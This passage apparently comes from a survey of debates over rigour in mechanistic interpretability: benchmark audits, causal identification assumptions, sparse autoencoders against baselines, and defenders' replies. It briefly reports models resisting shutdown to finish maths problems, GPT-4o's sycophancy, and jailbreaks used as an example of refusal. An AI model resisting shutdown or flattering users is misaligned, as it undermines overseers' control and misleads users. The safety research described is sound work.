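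The entries for finding variables improved on DAS by letting it learn non-linear combinations of activations. On RAVEL they raised the average match for a city's country from 58% to 70% in Llama 3.1, though one of them did not improve results for the variable that tracks carrying a one. Arad and colleagues were cautious about their winning entries because a sufficiently flexible search can find almost any variable, including one the model does not have, much as probes can memorise their labels. They asked for more controls to check that the search had not learned the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. The two entries scored about the same despite differing greatly in flexibility, which is mildly reassuring but does not replace a control task like the one Arora and colleagues had adapted the year before.

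### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

The best-known negative result about autoencoders comes from *AxBench* (2025), in which Zhengxuan Wu, Arora and colleagues, a largely Stanford group that included Geiger and Potts, compared several ways of steering a model's output towards a concept. Steering with autoencoder features worked less well than telling the model what to do in the prompt, an embarrassing result because prompting requires no knowledge of the model's internals. It also worked less well than a difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it and adds the result to the model's activations. In August of that year, Potts still described the field's success stories as rising fast in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025).

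Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer what they call a partial rebuttal. They kept the AxBench benchmark but used a supervised procedure to choose and label the features. Autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute and serves as a reference on the benchmark. The original result therefore partly reflected how features had been selected and labelled. The need for supervision weakens the rebuttal, though, because autoencoders attracted attention for finding features without it, and a researcher who has labelled examples could compute a difference in means instead.

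Probing produced a similar result. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, including Nanda, compared probes built on autoencoder features with ordinary logistic regression. They chose conditions in which autoencoders might help: few examples, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Logistic regression did better in all of them.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind then published negative results on a safety-related task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Simple probes on the raw activations again beat probes on sparse autoencoder features. In the title of their report, Lewis Smith and colleagues said the team was "deprioritising" research on sparse autoencoders. The year before, the team had released Gemma Scope, one of the most widely used collections of them.

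The team then argued for judging interpretability by measurable tasks that stand in for real safety problems. Nanda reasoned, much as Casper had two years earlier, that a technique that reveals what a model is computing should help with something researchers can score, and that without such a check they can easily mistake a plausible story for progress. Barez and colleagues call this approach pragmatic interpretability and list it among six directions for the field, alongside an "ambitious" one that still aims at complete mechanistic understanding.

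However, a probe that detects harmful prompts does not explain anything. It outperforms the autoencoder because the task supplies labels and requires only a detector. These results give people who need a detector good reason to skip the autoencoder, but they are weaker evidence about whether autoencoders help when nobody knows in advance what to look for, as would be the case for a safety researcher studying a deceptive model.

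### An audit of SAEBench

Autoencoder researchers have their own suite of tests, *SAEBench* (2025), which safety researchers led by Adam Karvonen and Can Rager built with Nanda and Samuel Marks as supervisors. It includes RAVEL and automatic scoring of how interpretable the features are. Researchers use it to choose between rival designs, which often differ only slightly, so if the scores are noisy, they may build on the wrong one.

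Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked the tests themselves. David Chanin is one of SAEBench's authors, so this is another case of insiders finding the fault. He audited six tests, of which two need explaining:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR):** the researcher trains a probe on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are men, and then switches off the features most associated with gender. The score is how much of the bias disappears.
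- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP):** the researcher trains one probe for each of several professions and switches off the features that matter most to one of them. The score is how much more that probe suffers than the others.

Chanin first ran every test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed, so any variation in the scores was noise. He used that variation to calculate how far apart two autoencoders must score, in one run each, before the difference is trustworthy.

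| Test | Average score | Smallest trustworthy difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, changing the chosen fact | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 500 features switched off | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 features, a difference has to be nearly as large as the score itself to be trusted. On one-feature probing, one of the better tests, Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 between a fully trained autoencoder and one whose directions were random. By Chanin's figures, that gap is too small to trust from single runs, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three.

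He then trained autoencoders and tested them at intervals during training. With 500 features switched off, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as if the autoencoders were getting worse. He also trained four variants of one design, three times each, to imitate the small design choices that researchers make. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measure only how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs its input. On several of the others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

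His last check used artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, so he could measure directly how well an autoencoder's directions matched the true ones. He trained 35 autoencoders of five types on these activations. Their scores on one-feature probing had a rank correlation of 0.70 with their true quality. At the standard setting of ten features, the correlation for TPP was −0.03. For SCR it was 0.65 at ten features but −0.64 at 500, where better autoencoders tended to get lower scores.

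Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder by giving it true features and their exact activations. At SCR's standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect one. He recommended that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

The most reliable test was the larger version of probing, inspired by Kantamneni and colleagues' study, which uses 113 datasets instead of the original five. Chanin thinks the other tests would also improve if they were enlarged. But nearly every autoencoder scored over 99% on the single-feature probing task with 16 features allowed, even though their true quality varied widely, so probing is better for spotting bad autoencoders than for ranking good ones.

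The audit relies on one language model for most of its tests, and its artificial activations may not closely resemble real ones. Chanin could not check RAVEL or automatic interpretability against known features, because both need real text or a real model. He therefore judged them only on consistency, which does not show that their results are correct.

### How much of the 2023 charge is out of date

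Casper's statement that meaningful benchmarks hardly existed was fair at the time but is no longer true. His complaint about ad hoc tests is also weaker now, because anyone with a new way to find circuits can submit it to MIB, which ranks it against others on several models. NLP researchers, including the critics Belinkov and Wiegreffe, did much of this work, as did safety researchers whom the critics had accused of neglecting evaluation.

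The field has shared benchmarks but still lacked an agreed standard in 2026, when Barez and colleagues proposed a unified framework with five dimensions for evaluating mechanistic claims. Some researchers also doubt that the field is ready for leaderboards. In image recognition, a public score could eliminate bad ideas quickly because everyone knew what was in the pictures. Interpretability researchers have to score a proxy, and if the proxy is poor, competition will produce methods that exploit it. SCR and the flexible variable searches show that this worry is realistic. Mueller and colleagues added unfamiliar tasks with this problem in mind, warning that repeated work on the same tasks can lead to improvements that don't carry over to others.

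The available benchmarks also provide little evidence about the failures that concern safety researchers most. MIB's test for variables excludes every example that the model answers wrongly, and the paper leaves the explanation of failures to later work. MIB's largest model has 8 billion parameters, and exact patching was already too slow to run on it. AxBench and RAVEL do test control, one of Casper's three aims, but in both the researcher names the concept beforehand. Of these benchmarks, only the one with planted trojans required people to find a fault that nobody had described to them, and it used an image classifier.

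## Do published papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers often make causal claims, for example that a circuit performs a task or that a feature controls a behaviour. A good score on a benchmark or an ablation test supports such a claim only if certain conditions hold, which are called identification assumptions. Two position papers from 2026 accuse the field of leaving these assumptions unstated, and both try to measure how often this happens.

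### Three levels of causal question

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims using Pearl's causal ladder, whose levels, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests but sometimes answers them when given a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around its training.

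| Level | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing those activations change whether the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work against new jailbreaks |
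| Counterfactual | On this one prompt, where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have caused refusal? | The change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

An association between activations and refusal can mislead because something earlier in the network may cause both. Suppose an early layer detects words about weapons and passes that information both to the layer a researcher is probing and to a later layer that triggers refusals. The probe will predict refusal well, but overwriting the probed layer may not affect refusals.

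The result of an intervention can mislead because it is usually an average. For example, a model might refuse 20 of 100 jailbreak prompts, then 70 after a researcher adds a "refusal" direction to its activations. Perhaps 50 prompts switched from compliance to refusal and none switched the other way, or perhaps 60 switched to refusal and 10 that the model used to refuse now succeed. The average is the same in both cases, but a safety team would care a great deal about the 10 prompts that now succeed.

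Joshi and colleagues think most counterfactual claims in interpretability are actually claims about interventions. They argue that a true counterfactual requires a causal model of what stays fixed when one thing changes. This seems too strict for simple cases. A researcher can rerun a prompt with one activation changed and the sampling randomness held fixed, and the new output shows what would have happened. The requirement matters when the question is about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. To answer that, someone has to decide which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm, and what else would have changed with it. Joshi and colleagues leave the question of when patching gives a true counterfactual to future research.

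### Validation and identification

Validating a result means checking that it holds up, for instance that a probe is accurate on new text or that a circuit reproduces the model's output. More than one explanation can pass every validation test, so identifying a cause requires showing that the evidence and the assumptions together rule out the other explanations.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from translation into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" needs a gender. Suppose every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, and one neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. A researcher could call it a "doctor" neuron, which would mean that the model infers gender from profession, or a "male" neuron, which would imply no bias. Both labels fit the data perfectly, and switching the neuron off would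 show that it matters but not which label is right. Only text in which the two properties don't occur together, such as a sentence about a male nurse, can distinguish the labels.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) argue that the field's criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation for a given behaviour, because several distinct circuits can match it equally well.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, object to researchers who report a validation score where they should state an assumption. They list what the usual scores leave untested:

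| Method | Usual score | Assumption the score does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the output | The effect runs through a route the model normally uses, and the circuit includes every route |
| Steering with autoencoder features | Change in behaviour | The features are the model's own basic units |
| Causal abstraction | Agreement between network and algorithm after a swap | The search found the variable in the network and did not fit a spurious match |
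| Probing with ablation | Damage done by the deletion | The property sits in one small part of the activations, and the deletion removed all of it |

Researchers have seen some of these assumptions fail. Makelov and colleagues successfully patched through a dormant neuron, which violates the assumption about patching, and Leask and colleagues found that features split further, which violates the assumption about autoencoders. Lin and Liu complain that such failures come to light one at a time, after publication, because nobody wrote the assumptions down beforehand. They point out that economists still argue about identification, but expect a paper that claims a causal effect to open with its strategy for identifying that effect, which gives critics something specific to dispute. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to adopt this habit without adopting any particular causal theory.

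### The audit

Lin and Liu chose ten papers on circuits, patching, autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. One coder assessed each abstract and searched the main text.

| What the coder looked for | Yes | In part | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causal claim in the abstract, with the strategy behind it | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| A statement of identification assumptions | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A test that could refute an assumption | 0 | 3 | 7 |
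| A clear separation between validation and identification | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A paper needed a dedicated section on its assumptions to get a "yes". The five papers in the bottom right-hand cell used a validation score as causal support, and three more did so in part. The two that kept validation separate from identification were Makelov and colleagues' paper and Marc Canby and colleagues' 2024 study of how reliable causal probing is. Both were written to expose failures of validation.

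Two people independently coded thirty papers, and neither found a section dedicated to causal assumptions in any of them. They judged that either 19 or 26 of the papers used a validation score as causal support, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between the two coders. The lower count includes all six papers on autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction, but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published work on patching illusions has made people who use activation patching more careful.

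The two coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Given how often each coder gave each answer, they would have agreed about 42% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.57 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42), or about 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a further recoding, agreement with the settled labels on this point was only 0.08. Lin and Liu take the disagreement as evidence that authors do not state their assumptions clearly, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear.

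### What the audit can and cannot show

The count of zero for the thirty papers is weaker evidence than it appears, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year. Abstracts do not contain sections, so the count was certain to be zero. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they did not recode the full texts, yet they call the zero a robust finding that the coders' disagreements do not undermine. Only the ten-paper audit provides evidence about the body of the papers.

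Reading only abstracts probably also inflated the other count. The coder who searched the main texts judged that both causal-abstraction papers only partly substituted validation for identification, because the papers discussed their scores with caveats. The coders who read only abstracts put all three papers of that type in the worst category.

Lin and Liu say they picked their ten papers to support an argument, not to estimate how common the problem is. They had no comparison group, so we can't tell from their audit whether mechanistic interpretability researchers disclose less than other language model researchers.

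Some of their descriptions of the papers are wrong:

- They say that Bricken and colleagues attributed behaviour to features in GPT-2. The model was a one-layer transformer that Anthropic trained for the study.
- They say that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.
- They list Atticus Geiger as a co-author of Makelov and colleagues' paper on the patching illusion. He co-wrote the reply that disputed it.
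- They fault Wang and colleagues for never engaging with Makelov and colleagues' concern about parallel routes, which appeared a year after the circuit paper.

These slips are minor, but in three cases the coding looks too harsh. Lin and Liu say that patching requires several assumptions, including that the circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for completeness and wrote in their abstract that their criteria pointed to remaining gaps, yet the coder recorded no test that could count against an assumption. The coder also recorded no statement of assumptions by Bricken and colleagues, although they set out what would have to be true of a dictionary of features for it to be useful, starting with "Suppose that a dictionary exists", and explicitly declined to say whether features are fundamental.

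The third case is *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023). Lin and Liu say it assumes that single neurons are the right causal units. But the paper tests explanations of single neurons in GPT-2 XL that other researchers had generated with GPT-4. It reports high error rates and little or no causal effect even for the most confident explanations, and ends by questioning whether neurons are the best level of analysis.

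These errors don't affect the finding that none of the ten papers has a section on identification assumptions, which readers can check in the papers. But the lack of a section is weak evidence that the researchers didn't consider their assumptions, since six of the ten papers discuss them somewhere.

### Who wrote the audited papers

The audit gives little support to NLP researchers who accuse the safety community of carelessness, because four of the ten papers come from academics in or close to NLP. Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and Christopher Potts co-wrote both causal-abstraction papers and the study of neuron explanations, which appeared at BlackboxNLP. Canby wrote the fourth with Julia Hockenmaier, an established NLP researcher, and others. None of the four has the section Lin and Liu want, and two of them are the only papers that the coder marked as making an explicit causal claim without naming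 a strategy.

All five papers that fully substituted validation for identification came from the mechanistic interpretability community, including both Anthropic papers, which supports the critics. The coder found partial substitution in three of the four academic papers and none in the other. But this comparison depends on one person's judgement of ten selected papers, and the larger audit's results for causal abstraction, a largely academic line of work, point the other way. On this evidence, papers from both communities commonly lack a separate section on assumptions.

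### How often the wording exceeds the evidence

Joshi and colleagues studied a related problem by comparing, for 186 claims from 50 papers, the level of evidence the method provides with the level the wording implies. From lowest to highest, "is decodable from" counts as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. Describing the result of activation patching as "the circuit" therefore overstates the evidence by one level, and writing that a model "encodes" a property on the basis of a trained probe overstates it by two.

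Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% used wording stronger than the method supports, mostly by one level. The average rate was 64% in circuit-discovery papers and 35% in applied ones. Overstatement was about as common in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so the limited space in abstracts does not explain it.

The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations, and people checked 43 of the claims against the papers. Seven models, including Opus, then relabelled all the claims. All seven agreed on the strength of the wording for only 34% of claims, and their overall agreement fell short of the threshold Joshi and colleagues had set in advance.

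Joshi and colleagues conclude that 47% to 54% of claims have this problem, depending on how one treats conventional phrases. That range looks too narrow, since the same Opus model produced a figure of 41.9% with a single fixed prompt. The paper also treats "encodes" inconsistently. Its coding rules class the word as a counterfactual claim, but its checklist for other researchers uses "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim that needs only evidence of association.

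The researchers coded hedged claims such as "may encode" as if they were unhedged, because they wanted to know what a hurried reader could conclude. They warn against citing the result as evidence that the field's findings are unreliable. They describe one paper that claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, and several groups then replicated its findings.

### Disclosure rules and checklists

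Lin and Liu want conferences such as NeurIPS to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, name the strategy for identifying it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test that could refute it, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
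5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if a key assumption were false.

For the indirect-object circuit, the listed assumptions would be that the circuit contains every route by which the model solves the task, that patching does not activate other routes, and that the model's preference for one name over the other captures the behaviour.

Lin and Liu expect some people to reply that the field is engineering and needs no causal theory. They answer that such researchers can describe their results without causal words. That would make papers more accurate but would not add evidence. They also expect authors to fill the section with boilerplate, and ask reviewers to tell real tests from perfunctory ones.

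A template can also lead researchers to check the wrong assumption. Lin and Liu write that if no canonical set of features exists, an autoencoder's features are arbitrary up to rotation. Sparsity already rules out most rotations, so a researcher who tested only for rotations would miss the real uncertainty, which is how finely the features divide.

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state, in a checklist, what quantity they measured, what level of evidence their method gives, what level their claim needs, which alternatives they have not ruled out, and what they varied to test robustness. If the claim needs a higher level of evidence than the method gives, they recommend running a stronger experiment or weakening the wording.

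Researchers who prefer the pragmatic approach, such as Nanda and his colleagues, raise the main objection. They can ask why identifying a unique cause matters if a technique succeeds on a well-chosen task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task predicts success on the real one only if it rules out explanations under which the technique would pass the first and fail the second. They cite autoencoder-based probes that did badly when the test data differed from the training data. Their reply is sound in principle, but they admit that nobody has yet shown that their framework can predict such failures in advance.

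Listing assumptions also doesn't show how researchers defined their variables. In *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, a LessWrong writer argues that variables have to be defined before identification can begin, and that this always involves judgement. In the refusal example, researchers have to decide whether a model that answers half of a harmful question and adds a warning has refused. Two teams could state identical assumptions and get different results because they labelled such cases differently. The writer wants researchers to share how they labelled cases as well as their code.

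### Auditing after publication

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts with two papers, from 2023 and 2024, that passed peer review but gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. A list of assumptions in each paper might have exposed the mismatch sooner.

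Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms that are too small for a paper, and revise them at any time. Much of this material is already scattered across forums, chat servers and social media, where it is easy to lose. Over time, the community would turn the practices that work into guidelines, which Lan and colleagues compare to the reporting standard that biologists adopted for microarray experiments in 2001. Another system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that readers could see which claims are in doubt if one of them fails.

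Lan and colleagues say they are not criticising how the community operates, since a young field benefits from working informally. They also don't want anyone to treat a completed checklist as proof of quality. They published the proposal through the ACL, whose members had complained about the newcomers.

In their survey, Barez and colleagues print citations of formally published work in orange and all others in green, and they remind readers that green does not mean less reliable. The two contradictory papers show that formal publication does not mean a finding is settled.

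### Scoring the methods themselves

Lee and colleagues ask whether each family of methods can meet ordinary scientific standards by producing claims that are falsifiable (a test could prove them wrong), reproducible (they hold across runs and on unfamiliar inputs) and predictive (they can be used to predict where a model will fail).

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
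| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models predict from concepts that experts have labelled, so an expert can correct a wrong concept and see the prediction change. For autoencoders, Lee and colleagues point to a refusal feature that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

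No method in Lee and colleagues' table meets all three standards, but the scores are their opinions, and they give no procedure for assigning them. The "yes" for probing seems inconsistent with their requirement that a reproducible interpretation hold on unfamiliar data, because Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that probes fail on such data. The table also omits circuits and activation patching, although Lee and colleagues say that causal and mechanistic methods produce falsifiable hypotheses more often than attention maps and similar visualisations do.

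## What do defenders say about novelty, citation and rigour in general?

Some defenders of mechanistic interpretability argue that its critics expect the wrong things from it. Their replies apply to almost any charge about novelty, citation or rigour, so each reply needs to be tested against particular cases.

### Is reinvention harmful?

The fullest argument over reinvention took place in the comments on one of Casper's 2023 forum posts. Casper had complained that safety researchers paid too little attention to outside work. In the survey he co-wrote with Räuker, one of the 21 subsections on methods covered circuits, and only four relied substantially on research from the safety community. To explain a circuit, a researcher has to guess what program the network might be running. Casper compared this to program synthesis, the automated writing of programs that meet a specification or fit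 a set of examples. As an example of neglected work, he pointed to researchers who had already extracted decision trees from neural networks and converted networks into short programs. He thought some of them were ahead of the safety community on its own goals.

One commenter thought it far too strong to call this reinvention. Another defended reinvention, arguing that people do not see every consequence of what they already know and that a new description can quickly reveal what the old one left hidden. This commenter added that working an idea out again teaches a person how to reach such ideas, which looking up the answer does not. Casper agreed that reframing is sometimes productive but said it can also do harm, as he thought the new vocabulary of superposition had.

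A third commenter said that groups often study the same topic under different names and saw nothing wrong with that. The commenter considered it a real problem when a group wastes effort because it has cut itself off, but argued that missing citations and overlapping concepts are consistent with either situation. As better evidence, the commenter asked Casper for an example of a researcher claiming a specific result as new when an identifiable earlier paper already contained it. Casper replied that his complaint was about the confusion and repeated work that followed, not only about citations.

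The commenter's standard is fair, and the program-synthesis example does not meet it, because Casper named no circuit study that repeated an earlier experiment. Some resemblances are also too general to count. A commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, who has a neuroscience background, pointed out that nearly every science turns something up or down to see what happens, so the use of ablation in two fields is weak evidence that one borrowed from the other.

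Sharkey, who wrote that post, said in reply to a comment that more familiarity with computational neuroscience might have saved mechanistic researchers some time, but not a huge amount. His own account of the field's history suggests they could have saved more. Neuroscientists had described neurons with several meanings, a property they call "mixed selectivity", perhaps as early as 1998, and had used sparse coding since 1996. Olah emphasised in 2018 that such neurons were an obstacle to interpreting networks, and Sharkey says several years then passed without much concrete progress. However, ignorance of the older work cannot explain the whole delay, because Olah's group had consulted Olshausen, a pioneer of sparse coding, by 2020.

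In the same 2023 thread, a developer of causal scrubbing, the likeliest case of independent rediscovery, replied that the team had known the work of Geiger and colleagues well before writing the post. The team had considered the two methods importantly different and had forgotten to cite the earlier one. Nobody can check this, but it is more believable because the developer was admitting a fault. The team therefore failed to credit work it already knew about, rather than rediscovering it independently.

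It also shows the limits of the argument for reframing, because two descriptions of one idea help only people who know that both exist. A reader who found causal scrubbing through the original post could not learn from it about causal abstraction, which would have supplied the missing check that changing a variable changes the output as predicted.

### Can early science rely on qualitative evidence?

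In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn (2024) respond to the demand for numbers by arguing that sciences often begin with striking observations and become quantitative later. Biologists, for example, saw cells long before anyone counted white blood cells to study cancer. They add that most researchers train in mature fields, where everyone knows what to measure, and may bring the wrong habits to a field that still disagrees about whether a "feature" is a sensible unit.

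They illustrate how summary statistics can mislead with Anscombe's quartet, four sets of points with the same averages, spreads and correlation. When plotted, one set is a curve and another is a straight line with a single outlier. They describe some interpretability papers as a kind of "Cargo-Cult Science", because their authors carefully measure a quantity without establishing that it tracks the property they care about. Anthropic itself made a version of this mistake. Its summary statistics favoured a new way of training sparse autoencoders, and researchers did not realise the statistics were misleading until they looked at the features.

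Numbers are also most useful for choosing between a few known hypotheses. In a new field, the right hypothesis may not have occurred to anyone, just as no physicist in the 1800s could have proposed nuclear fusion as the source of the Sun's energy.

Olah and Jermyn's main criterion for trusting a qualitative result is the "signal of structure", a pattern that could not have come from chance, the measuring instrument or anything else except the thing under study. Their examples include Robert Hooke's drawings of cells and the weights that connect curve detectors in InceptionV1. They find such evidence more convincing when other signs support it, such as a principled reason to look where the pattern was found. There is such a reason to look at weights, because the network computes with them.

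Defenders say that a strong enough pattern counts as evidence even if the researcher picked it out of hundreds of uninteresting ones. This partly answers Casper's complaint that the circuit researchers did not correct for the number of candidates. Suppose a pattern has one chance in 10²⁰ of appearing in random weights. A search through a billion candidates would find one by luck with a probability of about 10⁻¹¹, so no correction for multiple tests would change the conclusion. If the chance were one in 1,000, the same search would turn up about a million false discoveries.

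The criterion supports a claim that something is there, but Olah and Jermyn accept that people could still argue about how to interpret the curve detectors' weights. The criterion also doesn't show how often a method works, which readers need to know before using the method on a new network.

Some popular evidence fails the strict requirement to rule out other sources. Olah and Jermyn mention saliency maps, whose striking shapes may come from the input image. Heap and colleagues' test on untrained transformers showed that sparse autoencoder features have the same problem, since an autoencoder can find a clear pattern in activations simply because the text contains one. A feature that responds to Arabic script is therefore not evidence of learned structure until someone has ruled out the text as its source. Meeting the requirement takes the same randomised comparisons that the critics want.

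Olah and Jermyn's distrust of metrics has held up well, as Chanin's audit showed. But Chanin identified the bad metrics by measuring better, not by inspecting features.

### Is the field as young as it looks?

The argument for qualitative evidence depends on mechanistic interpretability being "pre-paradigmatic", Thomas Kuhn's term for a field whose researchers have not yet agreed on concepts, methods and standards. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey argues that this was never true of the field, because it inherited nearly all of these from computational neuroscience and connectionism.

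If he is right, researchers cannot use the field's youth to explain why they lacked known controls. But his account also helps the defenders, because the inherited standards were permissive. Neuroscientists accepted evidence that one neuron seemed to represent something interesting as a real contribution, as in a 2005 study of a human neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston. Researchers studying artificial networks in the 2010s also had a good reason to publish examples, since some colleagues doubted that the networks contained any interpretable structure.

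Sharkey thinks the field had won that argument by about 2021. A newly discovered neuron or circuit is therefore weaker evidence than it once was, and the kind of examples that could be used to answer a sceptic in 2015 cannot show that a method is reliable today.

He also warns that the inheritance may not be worth much, since computational neuroscientists have made limited progress on brains. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms*, a 2024 forum post, likens activation patching to brain-lesion experiments and, like the commenter who recommended Jonas and Kording's study, notes that such methods fail on a microprocessor. Several commenters on Sharkey's post thought the disagreement was largely about words, and that critics who call the field pre-paradigmatic usually mean that it has no *good* paradigm. Even if that is what they mean, a field without good concepts needs controls, because its researchers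 are less able to recognise an implausible result.

### Different aims and research taste

In 2022, Nanda distinguished mechanistic interpretability by its culture, including its research taste and its epistemics (how its researchers decide what to believe). One could reasonably defend the field on this basis, since people who hope to prevent a catastrophe may need to choose different problems from people who study language, and may prefer to share rough results quickly rather than wait for peer review.

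Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the two communities still have some different interests. NLP researchers draw more on linguistics and automata theory, the study of simple abstract machines. The newer mechanistic interpretability community is particularly interested in how abilities develop during training, although NLP researchers have studied this too. These differences of emphasis do not explain why a probe for honesty should need fewer controls than a probe for part of speech.

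Nanda once excluded the ROME paper on editing facts from mechanistic interpretability, but in July 2025 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that it was one of the field's earlier really good papers on language models.

Nanda cited the model-editing paper as a lesson in overconfidence when Wiblin asked for a widely publicised result that later research had weakened. He compared a model's factual knowledge to a database. After an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model also gave train directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced the old record. But it could equally have left the Paris record in place and added ten stronger ones for Rome. One test is to mention the Eiffel Tower and then ask where Barack Obama was born. An edited model may answer "Rome", which would suggest the added records. Nanda said he was not attacking the paper, and that its evidence of rich internal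 structure still stands. The difference matters for safety because a developer who had only masked a model's knowledge of bioweapons might believe the knowledge was gone.

Aims like these are a reason for more rigour. Nanda told Wiblin that he wants his safety team at Google DeepMind to be believed when it raises an alarm, so it also has to say when a worrying demonstration turns out to be harmless. He described a test in which models resisted being shut down before they had finished some maths problems. A colleague read the models' written reasoning, suspected that they were confused about what the user wanted, and changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. The models then stopped resisting. The team had started with the simplest method it could think of and never needed to examine the models' internals.

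The community's attitude to reading is harder to defend. Casper said he had often heard people advise junior safety researchers not to read much and to start projects instead. Nanda's 2025 advice to newcomers is milder. He recommended spending up to a month learning the basics broadly before starting projects of one to five days. This is sensible for learning to run experiments, but it matters what people read in that month. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular tutorials and guides often begin their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, which leaves out the control tasks of 2019 and the mediation study of 2020.

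### The critics' own record

Defenders can fairly point out that the older fields made the same mistakes, as Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves say. In the 2010s, researchers admired geometric patterns in word embeddings that did not always affect a model's behaviour, and later analyses showed that word frequency shaped the geometry more than meaning did.

Others criticised interpretability research as a whole before the split became public. In 2020 Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argued that the field relied too much on intuition and made too few falsifiable claims, using saliency maps and single-neuron studies as their main examples. That year Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who both worked on amnesic probing, urged NLP researchers to distinguish explanations that people find convincing from those that reflect what the model computes.

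The older NLP community also took time to correct itself. About two years passed between the first NLP probes and Zhang and Bowman's test on untrained networks, so mechanistic interpretability researchers were no slower with sparse autoencoders.

This rebuts any suggestion that the newcomers are uniquely careless, but not the main charge. The critics' warnings were worth reading because they came from experience, and the newcomers could have started from the corrected methods.

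### Potts on safety and success

Christopher Potts has ties to both camps. He is an NLP academic who helped develop causal abstraction, and he wrote his August 2025 essay for a meeting of academic and industry researchers that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire organised. He wants the field to continue in its "creative, chaotic way", with careful theory alongside wild experiments. He is reluctant to dismiss any line of research outright because he has seen neural networks go from being mocked as a dead end to being central to AI.

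He also wants deeper theory, analyses of phenomena that people care about, and more cases in which interpretability improves a model. His fourth request, that the field diversify away from AI safety, is the most awkward for anyone who defends the community by citing its aims. Potts thinks interpretability may eventually make AI safer but says he still has no success story. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them. People noticed the problem in its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the final stage of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as is publicly known, none of this work used a circuit or a learned feature.

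The example holds only if interpretability means the study of internal components. Elsewhere in the essay, to show that interpretability has improved models, Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks learn and behave. By that broader definition, the repair of GPT-4o was a success for interpretability. By the narrower one, some of the improvements he credits to the field would no longer count, though the better model designs he traces to induction heads still would.

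Potts also said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams testing its behaviour in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. This case for the field is more modest than the one that drew many people into it, and it resembles Nanda's. Nanda told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead, and he now expects the field to provide one useful safeguard among several.

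### Are the communities merging?

In 2023 Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic researchers to submit their work to NLP venues, arguing that shared conferences would help even people who disagreed about methods. BlackboxNLP then invited some of them to a panel on the divide. Nanda conceded there that his community's new effort to publish at general machine-learning conferences had not extended to specialised NLP venues. Participation in the other direction was more common, and experienced NLP researchers often spoke at meetings on mechanistic interpretability.

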